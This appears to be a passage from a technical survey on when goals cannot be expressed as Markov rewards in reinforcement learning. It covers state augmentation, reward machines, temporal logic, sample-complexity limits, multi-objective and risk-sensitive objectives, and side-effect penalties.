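The two-dose patient's goal would have been Markov if the engineers had included the morning dose in the evening state. Whether a goal is Markov therefore depends on the state as well as the goal, and changing the state is one way to deal with a goal that isn't Markov.

### What the state has to remember

Suppose a goal's utility u assigns one number to each history. Continuing a history h with further steps A adds u(h·A) − u(h). The goal depends on history, relative to a given state, if two histories end in the same state and some continuation adds more to one than the other. The patient's goal depends on history because both histories end in the state "evening", but the value of an evening dose depends on what happened in the morning.

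At one extreme, the state could be a full copy of the history. No two histories would then end in the same state, and every goal would be Markov. The general reward from Bowling and colleagues, which pays each step t for the change it makes to the utility of the history h, relies on such a state:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

A reward can be defined as the change in the history's utility at each step. Without a discount, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history minus that of the empty one. Bowling and colleagues note that the reward hypothesis holds trivially if rewards may depend on history in this way. But computing such a reward generally requires remembering the whole history, which may be too much for any bounded agent or observer.

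Most goals need far less memory. Two histories can share a memory entry if every continuation adds the same amount of value to both. Grouping histories by this test gives the smallest sufficient memory. The patient's evenings fall into two groups, so one bit is enough.

### One bit for the patient

State augmentation means adding a record of past events to the state. Here the record is whether the patient has already taken a dose.

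| State | Reward for a dose | Reward for skipping |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 1 | 0 |
| Evening, no dose so far | 1 | 0 |
| Evening, one dose so far | −11 | 0 |

The four possible days now have returns of 0, 1, 1 and −10, which are their true values. The environment is still a Markov decision process, because the new bit depends only on the previous state and action.

Adding the bit also gives the two coin-tossing patients different occupancy measures, because only the one who tosses again in the evening ever takes a dose in the third state. Their expected returns now match their true values. The patient who always takes exactly one dose now follows a stationary rule too, since the state contains what she previously had to remember.

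Similar repairs work for the other counterexamples. Bowling and colleagues mention follow-up work that resolves XOR with a simple procedure for constructing states. For the grid task "always move in the same direction", the state can include the last direction and the reward can be −1 for every change of direction. An agent that keeps moving in any one direction then avoids the penalties that an agent moving at random keeps getting.

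### Three costs of a larger state

The repair was easy because a table listed the true values and showed which event mattered. Usually somebody has to know in advance which event matters.

The state space also grows. Ten medicines, each taken or not, multiply the number of states by 1,024, or by 9,864,101 if their order matters too. A full record of one month, with two doses a day to take or skip, has 2⁶⁰ possible values, about a billion billion. A goal that depends only on how many days had a double dose needs a count from 0 to 30, plus the bit for the current day. The choice of record therefore greatly affects how often the agent visits each state, and so how much it can learn about that state.

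Finally, the agent has to be able to observe the record. Bowling and colleagues allow for a designer who observes more than the agent and sends it rewards. For example, a nurse might see every dose a patient takes, while a dispenser sees and controls only the evening one. The nurse's rewards are Markov in what she sees. But in the same state visible to the dispenser, an evening dose earns 1 if the patient took no morning dose and −11 if the patient did. If the patient takes a morning dose on a fraction m of days, the evening dose earns 1 − 12m on average. When m is below one twelfth, the dispenser does best to give the dose every evening, which harms the patient on days with a morning dose. A correct reward does not prevent this, because the dispenser cannot tell the days apart.

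### Reward machines

A reward machine is a compact way to write down both the record and the reward. It is a finite automaton, a device with finitely many internal states that changes state as events occur. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, extend their original proposal of 2018. They start from a set P of events that the agent can detect, and a labelling function L that lists the events in each step. The machine then has five parts:

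- U, a finite set of machine states;
- u₀, the machine state in which it starts;
- F, a set of terminal states, which end the task;
- δᵤ, a function that takes the machine state and the events of the latest step and gives the next machine state;
- δᵣ, a function that assigns an ordinary Markov reward to each machine state.

When the agent moves from s to s′ by action a while the machine is in state u, it earns the reward that δᵣ(u) gives to the step (s, a, s′). The machine then moves to δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)). An ordinary Markov reward is a machine with a single state.

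The running example is an office laid out as a grid. The agent must fetch coffee and take it to a delivery point without stepping on the fragile decorations, which would break.

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | Coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | Decoration | End | 0 |
| u₀ | Anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | Office | End | 1 |
| u₁ | Decoration | End | 0 |
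| u₁ | Anything else | u₁ | 0 |

Suppose the agent goes to the office first, then to the coffee, then back to the office. On the first visit to the office, the machine stays in u₀ and the reward is 0. Reaching the coffee moves the machine to u₁. The second visit to the office gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. The agent may have entered the office by the same step both times, so no Markov reward on grid positions could reward one visit and not the other. But the reward is Markov on pairs of a position and a machine state, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can use those pairs as its states.

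The machine's known structure also speeds up learning in the larger state space. After each real step, a method from Toro Icarte and colleagues computes the reward the agent would have received, and the machine state it would have moved to, from every other machine state. An agent that enters the office without coffee therefore also learns how to reach the office once it has some. With Q-learning, this method still converges to an optimal policy. A second method splits the task into one subtask for each move between machine states. It can learn quickly but may find a worse route, because in the coffee subtask the agent heads for the nearest coffee even when getting it elsewhere would make the whole trip shorter.

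*Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) bounds how much reward a learner loses while exploring, for reward machines whose transitions may be random. One leading term of the bound depends on the number of observations and actions in the environment, and another on the number of machine states and events. The bound adds these terms, whereas treating every combination of observation and machine state as an unrelated state would multiply them. Both terms still include a factor for how long it takes to get from one combined state to another, which may be large for a task with many stages.

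A machine with finitely many states is also limited in what it can track. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that it can distinguish only histories that can be told apart using regular expressions, and they note that it cannot count how often the agent has reached a state. It can count up to a fixed limit by using one state per value, but the rule "no more tablets than meals so far" needs unlimited counting if the treatment has no end.

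### From rewards for behaviour to temporal logic

The idea of rewarding behaviour over time and building the state to match predates reward machines. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) argued that the Markov assumption is often inappropriate, especially for rewards. They attached values to formulas about the past and gave an algorithm that automatically builds the larger state needed to turn such a problem into an equivalent one with a Markov reward.

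Their logic, explained in *Representing Rewards with PLTL*, adds the operators "previously" and "since" to "and", "or" and "not". "Previously f" holds if f was true one step ago. "f since g" holds if g was true at some point and f has been true ever since. The patient's rewards become 1 for "a dose now and not previously a dose", and −11 for "a dose now and previously a dose". The number of extra states created depends on the translation method. The sequel, *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (1997), uses a different translation, suited to solvers that can ignore irrelevant parts of the state.

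Linear temporal logic, or LTL, more often looks forward. Engineers first used it to specify how computer systems should behave, so that they could verify them. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, describe four operators:

- X φ: φ is true at the next step;
- F φ: φ is true now or at some later time;
- G φ: φ is true now and always;
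- ψ U φ: φ becomes true at some time, and ψ is true until then.

"Always avoid the fire" is written G ¬fire, where ¬ means "not". "Visit the charging station again and again" is G F station. F station means that the agent visits the station at least once, now or later. Adding G in front means that this must hold at every moment, so there is always another visit to come. The reverse order, F G station, would require the agent to arrive at some point and never leave.

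An LTL formula is either true or false of an endless trajectory, and a policy's value is the probability that the formula is true of the trajectory it produces. These values rank all policies, so the formula defines a goal in the strict sense used here. Unlike a reward machine, however, it cannot give partial credit. A robot that touches the fire once in a year scores the same as one that never leaves the fire. Subramani and colleagues prove that reward machines and LTL can each express goals that the other cannot (see "Learning richer models of the goal").

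To use a formula in training, one first translates it into an automaton that reads the trajectory step by step. For endless trajectories, this is usually a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. "Always avoid the fire" needs two states, an accepting state "safe so far" and a non-accepting state "burnt". "Visit again and again" also needs two, an accepting state "just visited" and a non-accepting state "waiting". For "eventually stay at the station for good", the automaton has to guess when the final stay begins. A limit-deterministic automaton restricts where such guesses can occur, and learning methods typically let the agent make them as extra actions.

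Automata of this general type can check ω-regular objectives, a broader class of goals that includes every goal LTL can state.

### How a discount can change the goal

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure, which is to translate the formula into an automaton, combine the automaton with the environment, attach rewards to the transitions of the combined process, and run a standard algorithm such as Q-learning. The difficulty is choosing rewards so that the policy that maximizes them is also the policy most likely to satisfy the formula.

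An agent with the goal "eventually reach the goal state" might receive a reward of 1 on first arrival, with a discount factor of 0.99. A risky route reaches the goal state in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails for good. A slow route has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving at each step, so an agent that stays on it will eventually arrive with probability 1. The slow route is therefore better under the stated goal, but its expected return is only about 0.09, compared with 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89 for the risky route. A discount factor of 0.99999 would correct the order in this environment, but a slow enough route would reverse it again.

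Alur and colleagues prove that this problem has no general solution. They give a set of states and actions for which every discounted reward machine makes the wrong policy optimal under some transition probabilities. The learner doesn't know these probabilities beforehand, so nobody can choose the discount to suit them. The proof doesn't rely on the machine having finitely many states, so it also covers rewards between 0 and 1 that depend on the whole history.

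This is consistent with the general construction above, which gives every utility a history-based reward, because the two differ in the discount. Without a discount, a reward of 1 on the first arrival makes expected return equal to the probability of arriving. Memory makes it possible to distinguish histories, but a fixed discount still makes late successes count for less than early ones.

Using the long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum solves part of the problem. For "eventually reach", the machine can give a reward of 1 at every step after the first arrival, so the long-run average is the probability of arriving. For "always avoid", it can give a reward of 1 at every step until the first violation and 0 afterwards. Alur and colleagues show that both reward schemes preserve the goal.

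Alur and colleagues prove that, for "again and again", no single machine that reads only the events works in every environment. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 for each visit to the station. A policy that is certain to visit every thousandth step always satisfies the formula, but it averages only 0.001 per step. Another policy visits at every step in half of its runs and never visits in the other half. It averages 0.5, so it gets more reward even though it satisfies the formula only half the time. More elaborate machines fail in the same way once the visits are far enough apart. They left open whether a machine built for a particular set of states and actions could succeed.

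*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) handles goals for which no finite beginning can spoil success. It also assumes that the agent can get from any combined state of environment and automaton to any other. If some policy satisfies such a goal with positive probability, another satisfies it with certainty, because the agent can always return to the part of the environment where it succeeds. The assumption excludes permanent failures such as the one on the risky route.

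### What finite data can guarantee

Even with a suitable way to state the goal, a learner has to find a good policy from limited experience. The standard guarantee is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, the learner must output a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it uses can depend on ε, δ and the size of the environment, but not on the environment's unknown transition probabilities.

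Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula allows such a guarantee if and only if a fixed number of initial steps is always enough to determine whether the formula is true. "No double dose in the next hundred days" meets this condition, but "never a double dose" and "eventually reach the goal" do not.

They explain the negative half with two environments. In each, the agent starts in a state g and wants to reach h. One action leads from g to h with probability p at each attempt, the other leads to a dead end q with the same probability, and otherwise the agent stays in g. The two environments differ only in which action is which. Until the agent has left g at least once, it can do no better than guess. The chance that N attempts all leave it in g is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, which gives a lower bound on the number of samples:

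N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1, the learner needs at least 1,609 samples if p is one in a thousand and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Because p can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough for every p. This holds even for a learner that can test any action in any state without first having to reach that state. Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms and found that the number of samples needed for a good policy rose steeply as p fell.

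This result does not hold for discounted rewards because discounting can make the difference between the two actions negligible, which is also how it can change the goal. With a discount of 0.99 and p at one in a million, even the right action has an expected return of only about 0.0001. Choosing the wrong one therefore lowers the return very little, and the learner can still meet its guarantee.

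Yang and colleagues list several ways around their theorem. One can put a deadline on the goal, accept whatever accuracy the learner reports, assume something about the environment, such as its smallest transition probability, or relax the formula with discounts. The relaxed formula matches the original only in a limit that training never reaches. They conjectured that such relaxed goals are PAC-learnable, and *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) proves this for a version with two discount factors. The guarantee applies to the relaxed goal, whose best policy may not be the best one for the original formula.

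*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives up the fixed number of samples and learns "eventually reach" without converting it into rewards. In stage k, its algorithm uses 1/2ᵏ as the guess for the smallest transition probability, and also as the permitted error and the permitted probability of failure. Eventually the guess falls below the true value, and the permitted error falls below the gap between the best policies and the next best. From then on, each stage yields an exactly optimal policy except with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

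Palasamudram and colleagues argue that the method extends to every ω-regular objective, because each reduces to reaching the states from which success is certain. They contrast it with a 2024 method by Le and colleagues, which converts LTL into long-run average rewards and converges in the limit, but gives no indication of when optimal policies emerge. The new algorithm does not contradict Yang and colleagues, because it has no access to the true probabilities and so cannot detect when it has passed the last failure. This is a serious limitation for anyone deciding whether a trained policy is ready to use.

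In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) argues that earlier LTL methods with optimality guarantees need too many samples and leave it unclear how to set their key parameters. Shao offers a more efficient algorithm.

### When nobody knows which events matter

Reward machines and temporal formulas both require someone to list the relevant events in advance. In reward learning, people often can't supply that list. They can tell that one trajectory is worse than another without being able to say which earlier event made it worse. The test for the smallest memory doesn't help either, because it requires knowing the utility of every history, which is what the learner is trying to find out. The learner therefore has to infer what to record about the past together with the reward.

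Even if every event is recorded, the data may never include the combination that matters. Thirty yes-or-no events form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples that might interact as the two doses do. If each event happens independently on one day in twenty, a given pair occurs together about once in 400 days and a given triple about once in 8,000. Christiano and colleagues' window of four observations keeps the record short but drops everything older. When a network reads the whole history, as reward models for language models read a whole transcript, training determines which events affect the reward. Methods that learn a reward machine from feedback search for a small record instead. Both approaches still need examples in which the relevant events differ.

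These machines and formulas also require those events to be logged. Suppose grapefruit juice at breakfast makes an evening dose harmful, but nobody logged breakfast. People who know how the patient felt will give different ratings to days that look identical in the log, and no machine or formula built from the logged events can account for the difference.

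## Goals about risk, several objectives or what stays possible

Adding memory solved the problem with the two-dose patient's goal because that goal is an average of daily values. Some goals don't have this form. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate study goals that combine several objectives, goals that involve caution about risk, and goals about what the agent could do. They find that a single Markov reward can almost never rank stationary policies the way a goal in any of these classes does. The reasons differ between classes, and a longer memory helps in only some cases.

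### Several objectives

Suppose a clinic gives a patient one of two painkillers. The strong one provides 4 units of relief and 0 of alertness, and the mild one provides 0 units of relief and 4 of alertness. If the clinic chooses the strong painkiller with probability p, the expected returns are J₁ = 4p for relief and J₂ = 4 − 4p for alertness.

To rank policies, the clinic needs a rule for combining the two numbers. Skalse and Abate give four examples:

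- Lexicographic: the policy with more relief is better, and alertness only breaks ties.
- Worst-case: a policy's score is the lower of its two expected returns.
- Threshold: a policy's score is the number of objectives that reach a set level.
- Constrained: relief must reach a set level. Policies that reach it beat those that don't. Among those that reach it, more alertness is better, and among the rest, more relief is better.

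The table applies three of these rules with a level of 3.

| Probability of the strong drug | Relief | Alertness | Worst-case score | Levels of 3 reached | Rank under the constrained rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5th |
| ¼ | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4th |
| ½ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3rd |
| ¾ | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1st |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2nd |

A Markov reward assigns a number x to the strong drug and y to the mild one, so its expected return is px + (1 − p)y. This is a straight line in p, so it can only rise, fall or stay level. But the worst-case score peaks at p = ½, the best p under the constrained rule is ¾, and the threshold score is lower in the middle than at either end.

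The lexicographic rule does work here, with relief as the reward, because two policies with equal relief also have equal alertness. It fails once a third drug provides 4 units of relief and 1 of alertness. The clinic prefers this drug to the strong one. But it prefers the strong drug to a mixture that uses the mild drug with a tiny probability δ and the third drug otherwise, because the mixture provides only 4 − 4δ units of relief. As δ shrinks, the mixture's expected return under any Markov reward approaches that of the third drug. The strong drug must therefore have an expected return at least as high as the third drug's, although the clinic prefers the third drug.

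### Why only a weighted sum works

Skalse and Abate prove that if any Markov reward ranks policies as such a rule does, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards does so too:

R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a).

The proof uses the fact that expected return is linear in the occupancy measure η.

1. Each objective has expected return Jᵢ = η · Rᵢ, and the single reward has J = η · R.
2. The rule looks only at the values J₁ to Jₖ. Two policies with the same values therefore tie, and R must give them the same expected return.
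3. The achievable occupancy measures fill a solid region. From a point inside it, one can move a little way in any direction in which policies differ. A move that leaves every Jᵢ unchanged must leave J unchanged as well.
4. By a standard result of linear algebra, J is then a weighted sum of J₁ to Jₖ, apart perhaps from a constant that has no effect on the ranking.

The exceptions are cases in which the rule has little to combine. The lexicographic rule reduces to one reward if all the objectives that distinguish between policies rank them in the same order or in exactly opposite orders, as relief and alertness did with two drugs. The worst-case rule reduces to one reward if the same objective is lowest under every policy, and the threshold rule does if the choice of policy never affects which levels are reached. The constrained rule reduces to one reward if both objectives rank policies identically,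 if no policy exceeds the required level, or if every policy reaches it.

The theorem resembles a result that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that a group and each of its members have utility functions, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Harsanyi showed that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In the reinforcement learning version, objectives replace members and trajectories replace outcomes. Harsanyi assumed finitely many outcomes and considered every gamble over them. There can be infinitely many trajectories, and policies can produce only some of the gambles over them, so Skalse and Abate needed a separate proof. Both results exclude some preferences that seem reasonable. Someone with one dose for two equally ill patients might prefer tossing a coin to choosing either patient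 outright, but under a weighted sum the coin toss can never be better than both choices.

Letting the reward depend on the whole history does not remove this limit, because expected return still averages over trajectories. A coin toss between the two drugs therefore always scores halfway between them. A clinic that prefers the coin toss to both drugs violates the independence axiom, and the lexicographic rule violates continuity.

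Skalse and Abate offer a different intuition. An agent that repeatedly chooses between two kinds of reward should consider which kind it has less of so far, and a stationary policy can't do that. This is true if the rule scores each trajectory separately. But their rules compare expected returns, and for any policy with memory there is a stationary policy, usually a randomized one, with the same occupancy measure and so the same expected return on every objective.

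The order in which rewards are combined and averaged therefore matters. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) lists several ways to combine separate rewards into one training signal, including a weighted sum, the lowest reward, a smoothed version of the lowest reward, and a low quantile, which makes the policy less conservative than using the lowest reward. If the clinic took the lower of relief and alertness each day and then averaged, every policy would score 0, because each drug provides only one of the two. An ordinary reward can express this daily goal, but it differs from the goal of balancing relief and alertness over many days.

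The same mathematics covers uncertainty about the environment. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats the return in each possible environment as a separate objective. The worst-case rule then gives a robust decision problem, in which the agent chooses the policy with the highest return in its least favourable environment.

### Goals about the distribution of behaviour

All these rules are functions of the occupancy measure, and apart from the exceptions they are nonlinear. Research on "concave-utility" reinforcement learning studies such objectives in general, replacing the linear formula η · R with a function F(η) that need not be linear. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives examples that include exploring an environment, imitating a demonstrator and matching a target distribution. A fixed weighting of several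 rewards is the special case equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

Suppose the clinic is running a trial and wants to give each drug to half of its patients. It could measure evenness by the entropy −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), where p is the fraction of patients who get the first drug. The entropy is 0 if all patients get the same drug and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when p is ½. A Markov reward can make the even split optimal only by giving both drugs the same reward, and then every other split is optimal too. Skalse and Abate similarly show that in rock, paper, scissors, no Markov reward makes "play each with equal probability" the only optimal policy.

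### Risk

A person may prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble returns 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this caution with a concave utility function, under which each extra unit of return adds less utility than the one before. If utility is the square root of the return, the guaranteed 5 has a utility of √5 ≈ 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of ½ × √11 ≈ 1.66.

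For a single choice, the utilities can serve as rewards, but this can fail when rewards accumulate. Suppose the agent has already received either 0 or 20 when it faces this choice, and the state doesn't show which. With 0 so far, the certain 5 is better. With 20 so far, the certain 5 brings utility to √25 = 5, while the gamble gives ½ (√31 + √20) ≈ 5.02, so the gamble is slightly better. A reward that depends only on the current step can't favour the certain 5 in the first case and the gamble in the second.

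Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result. Suppose two Markov rewards, with the same discount factor γ of at least 0.5, rank all endless sequences of steps in the same order. Their returns then satisfy

G₁ = b G₂ + a, with b > 0.

Such a change, called affine, rescales and shifts all returns but does not change the preferred gamble. A Markov reward's return therefore can't equal the square root, logarithm, exponential utility or quadratic utility of another reward's return.

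Three steps with rewards of 0, 0.36 and 1 show why. Repeating the middle step forever gives a return of 0.36/(1 − γ). If γ is at least 0.5, some sequence of the other two steps has the same return. Each use of the step worth 1 adds 1, γ, γ² or a later power, depending on when it happens, and a selection of these terms can add up to any number from 0 to 1/(1 − γ). (With γ = 0.5, this is how binary notation works.) A second reward that ranks all sequences in the same order must preserve the tie, so its middle value must also lie 36% of the way from its lowest value to its highest. Taking the square root of each reward would move the middle value to 0.6 and break the tie.

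Skalse and Abate don't know whether the condition on the discount is strictly necessary, but the result fails for some small discount factors. With γ = 0.1, the first step where two sequences differ outweighs all later steps. Step rewards of 0, 1 and 2 therefore rank all sequences in the same order as rewards of 0, 1 and 2.1, although neither return is an affine function of the other. This matters little in practice because the discount factor is usually at least 0.9.

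More importantly, the theorem considers every sequence of steps, including those that are impossible in a particular environment. In a tree-shaped environment, where each state can be reached by only one path, the last step identifies the whole trajectory. A designer can then set the reward for that step to produce any total, including the square root of the original return. Skalse and Abate give this exception little weight because it requires detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward may lead to different behaviour elsewhere. However, adding the full history to the state turns any environment into a tree, so memory can solve this problem, although it can't solve the clinic's.

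Exponential utility doesn't even need memory if the discount can vary from step to step, as Bowling and colleagues allow. Take u = 1 − exp(−αG), where G is the undiscounted return and α sets the degree of caution. Adding a step with reward r before a continuation A gives

u(r, then A) = (1 − exp(−αr)) + exp(−αr) u(A).

This is a Markov reward of 1 − exp(−αr) with a discount of exp(−αr), which lies between 0 and 1 as long as r isn't negative. It works because an agent's attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on what it already has under exponential utility, as it would under the square root.

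### Recording the reward so far

For most attitudes to risk, the agent doesn't need its full history. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add one number to the state, which they call "stock". It starts at some chosen amount c₀ and changes with each reward:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ + rₜ₊₁) / γ.

Without a discount, the stock is the starting amount plus the rewards so far. When rewards are discounted, dividing by γ keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones. The method extends a 2011 proposal by Bäuerle and Ott.

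To maximise the expected value of f(c₀ + G) for some utility function f, one can use the history-based reward of Bowling and colleagues, with the full history reduced to the stock. Without a discount, it is

f(cₜ₊₁) − f(cₜ).

If the reward is the increase in the square root of the stock, an agent with a stock of 0 gets 2.24 for the certain 5 and an average of 1.66 for the gamble. With a stock of 20, it gets 0.53 for the certain 5 and an average of 0.55 for the gamble. These rewards are Markov on pairs of a state and a stock, and maximizing them leads to the right choice in both cases.

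With a discount, the method requires that shrinking all outcomes by the factor γ never reverse a preference. The square root meets this condition, but exponential utility doesn't, because it becomes nearly risk-neutral for small gambles. With exponential utility, the agent would also need to know how much time has passed. For endless tasks, the proof also requires a limit on how steep f can be, which the square root exceeds near 0.

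Stock also helps with conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, a common measure in finance that averages the return over the worst share τ of outcomes. With τ = ½, the gamble between 11 and 0 scores 0. It scores higher than the certain 5 only if τ is above about 0.92. CVaR is not the expectation of any utility function, but it can be computed as

CVaR = max over b of { b + E[min(G − b, 0)] / τ }.

For a fixed target b, the method only has to optimise the expected shortfall below the target, which is an expected utility. It therefore searches over targets and starts the stock at −b, so that the stock measures how far the agent still is from the target.

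Ávila Pires and colleagues tested a neural-network agent on four-by-four grids. In one grid, one corner gave a reward of 2 and another corner gave −1, and the agent had to finish with the return specified by its starting stock. Over 30 training runs, requests for 7, 3 and −8 produced average returns of 6.95, 3.00 and −7.87. A single trained agent could meet all these requests, whereas with ordinary rewards each request might need a separately trained agent.

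In another grid, the agent could go to a safe cell worth 1 or to a cell worth 3 surrounded by cells that gave a reward of −2 half of the time. It chose the safe cell when τ was small and took the risk more often as τ rose. In some runs it ended with a return of 0, which is a mistake at any level of caution. Ávila Pires and colleagues attribute these failures to errors in the estimated returns, which can make all actions look equally good.

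Adding a record of past rewards, or stock, to the state does not let a reward express every attitude to risk. Suppose a policy is acceptable only if it is certain to avoid a negative return, and all unacceptable policies are equally bad. A one-in-a-million chance of a loss is then as bad as a certain loss. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that no reward on states and stock can express this goal, because it is not an expected utility. Their method works with the full distribution of returns, so it can still optimise this goal when tasks have a fixed maximum length and no discount.

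### What stays possible

The instruction "you should always be able to return to the start" doesn't require an agent to return. It is a modal task, like never being out of reach of a hospital, and the name comes from the philosophical term for facts about possibility and necessity. A modal reward

R◇(s, a, T)

depends on the state, the action and the environment's transition function T. In their example, the agent gets 1 for reaching a goal state and −1 for entering a state from which it can't get back to the start.

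Suppose a warehouse robot can reach a shelf by a short route through a door or by a longer route around it. Reaching the shelf earns a reward of 1, with a time penalty of 0.1 for the short route and 0.3 for the long one. The run ends at the shelf, which is right behind the door. In the old building, the door opens from both sides. In the new one, it locks behind the robot, but taking the long route leaves it open. To keep the steps identical, the two routes end at different sides of the shelf.

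A wall separates the two sides, so a robot that came through the door cannot leave by the long route, while a robot on the other side can always go back the way it came.

| Route | Total if the door opens from both sides | Total if the door locks |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 1 − 0.1 − 1 = −0.1 |
| Long | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 |

The robot takes the same steps in both buildings, which differ only in a step it never takes, back through the door. An ordinary reward therefore gives each route the same total in both buildings and ranks the routes correctly in only one of them. Adding a memory of past steps doesn't help, because those steps are the same in both buildings.

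Skalse and Abate's theorem on modal rewards has two parts. First, in any one known environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies exactly as the modal reward does. Inserting the known transition function into R◇ produces this reward, which is a function of the state and action. Second, no single ordinary reward does this in all environments, unless the modal reward is "vacuous", meaning that its dependence on the environment never affects the ranking. The second part follows directly from the definition of "vacuous", so the theorem is interesting because of how many ordinary instructions turn out to be modal.

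One could object that the first part is enough, since a computer with a model of the environment can work out which states allow a return. Skalse and Abate reply that reinforcement learning is meant for unknown environments. Their reply is weaker for agents that learn a model as they go, but even these agents need the instruction in its modal form, because it specifies what to compute from the model.

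Skalse and Abate also sketch a way to learn modal tasks without a full model, though they did not implement it. The agent learns how well it could do at certain side tasks, such as returning to the start, and its main reward depends on these estimates. For "never enter a state from which you could quickly reach danger", the side task gives a reward of 1 for reaching danger, with a discount factor of 0.7, and the task's estimated value is subtracted from the main reward. The penalty is 1 when danger is one step away, 0.49 at three steps and about 0.04 at ten. This instruction could be safer than "never enter danger" if a training simulation understates how easily things go wrong.

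### Measures of side effects

Research on side effects already uses rewards of this kind. The aim is to stop an agent from causing damage that its reward doesn't cover, which Skalse and Abate describe as making the agent more robust to a misspecified reward. They cite work by Krakovna and colleagues on relative reachability and by Turner and colleagues on a measure called attainable utility preservation.

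Relative reachability compares the agent's current state with a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted from doing nothing, and penalises the agent for states that have become harder to reach. Suppose the robot can reach all ten locations in the warehouse from the baseline, but the locked door leaves it with only one. If reachability is either 1 or 0, the robot has lost nine of the ten, so the average loss is 0.9. If the door opens from both sides, the loss is 0.

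Attainable utility preservation is based on side tasks instead of states. It penalises an action by how much it changes the value the agent could achieve on those tasks, compared with doing nothing. If the side task is to reach a charging station outside, worth 1, then walking through the locking door reduces the achievable value from 1 to 0, so the penalty is 1. The usual form penalises gains as well as losses, so it also discourages the agent from acquiring new abilities.

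Neither penalty requires anyone to list every kind of damage in advance, but the designer must still choose the baseline, the side tasks and the size of the penalty. A poor choice can permit harm or prevent useful work.

### Specialised algorithms

Researchers can pursue these goals without reducing them to a single reward. Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms for lexicographic, constrained and risk-sensitive goals. They also suggest that a general method could handle any smooth function of the expected returns by following its gradient.

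A patrol task shows what a specialised algorithm can add. In Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*

In one example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability is optimal, and the agent then spends a third of its time in each of the three places.

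No fixed weighting of the three rewards reliably produces this behaviour. Let each step at the base earn 1:

- If the regions have different weights, the best policy ignores the one with the lower weight.
- If both weights are above 1, the best policy spends no time at the base.
- If both are equal and below 1, the best policy returns to the base on every second step, which leaves too little time for the regions.
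- If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same, so nothing favours the right one.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore add the weights to the state and keep adjusting them. A region's weight rises when the agent has recently spent too little time there and falls when it has spent more than enough. They prove that in the long run the agent meets both requirements with probability 1, and that its time at the base comes close to the maximum if the adjustments are small. But the weights never settle on a single optimal policy, so the agent has to keep adjusting them for as long as it runs. With the weights as memory, the agent behaves as the goal requires, although no single reward ranks all policies as the goal does.

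If a limit applies to each run and not just to the average, the agent can track how much of the limit it has used. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost to the state and reduces the reward when the cost goes over the limit. The same approach covers limits on expected cost, on the probability of exceeding a budget, and on the CVaR of the cost. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses a bounded penalty instead of an infinite one. This makes it possible to limit both the lost reward and the total violation.

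With these algorithms, reinforcement learning can pursue such goals. They don't solve the problem for reward learning, because someone has to supply the separate objectives, the rule that combines them and any thresholds. A method that fits one Markov reward to people's choices provides none of these.

### How much a single reward can lose

A weighted sum may still be good enough if it leads to nearly the right policy. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy improves one objective without making another worse. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, cite an earlier result that every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some choice of weights if policies may be random. They show that this fails for deterministic policies, and that even with random policies, choosing the weights can give poor control over which policy results.

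In the clinic example, whether a weighted sum selects the best policy depends on which drugs are available. Suppose the clinic can also use a third drug that provides 3 units of relief and 3 of alertness. This drug is the best choice under the worst-case rule, and a weighted sum selects it whenever neither weight is more than three times the other, so rough weights are enough. Without the third drug, the best policy is the coin toss, with a worst-case score of 2. Unequal weights then select a policy of always using one of the original drugs, which scores 0, and equal weights make all policies tie.

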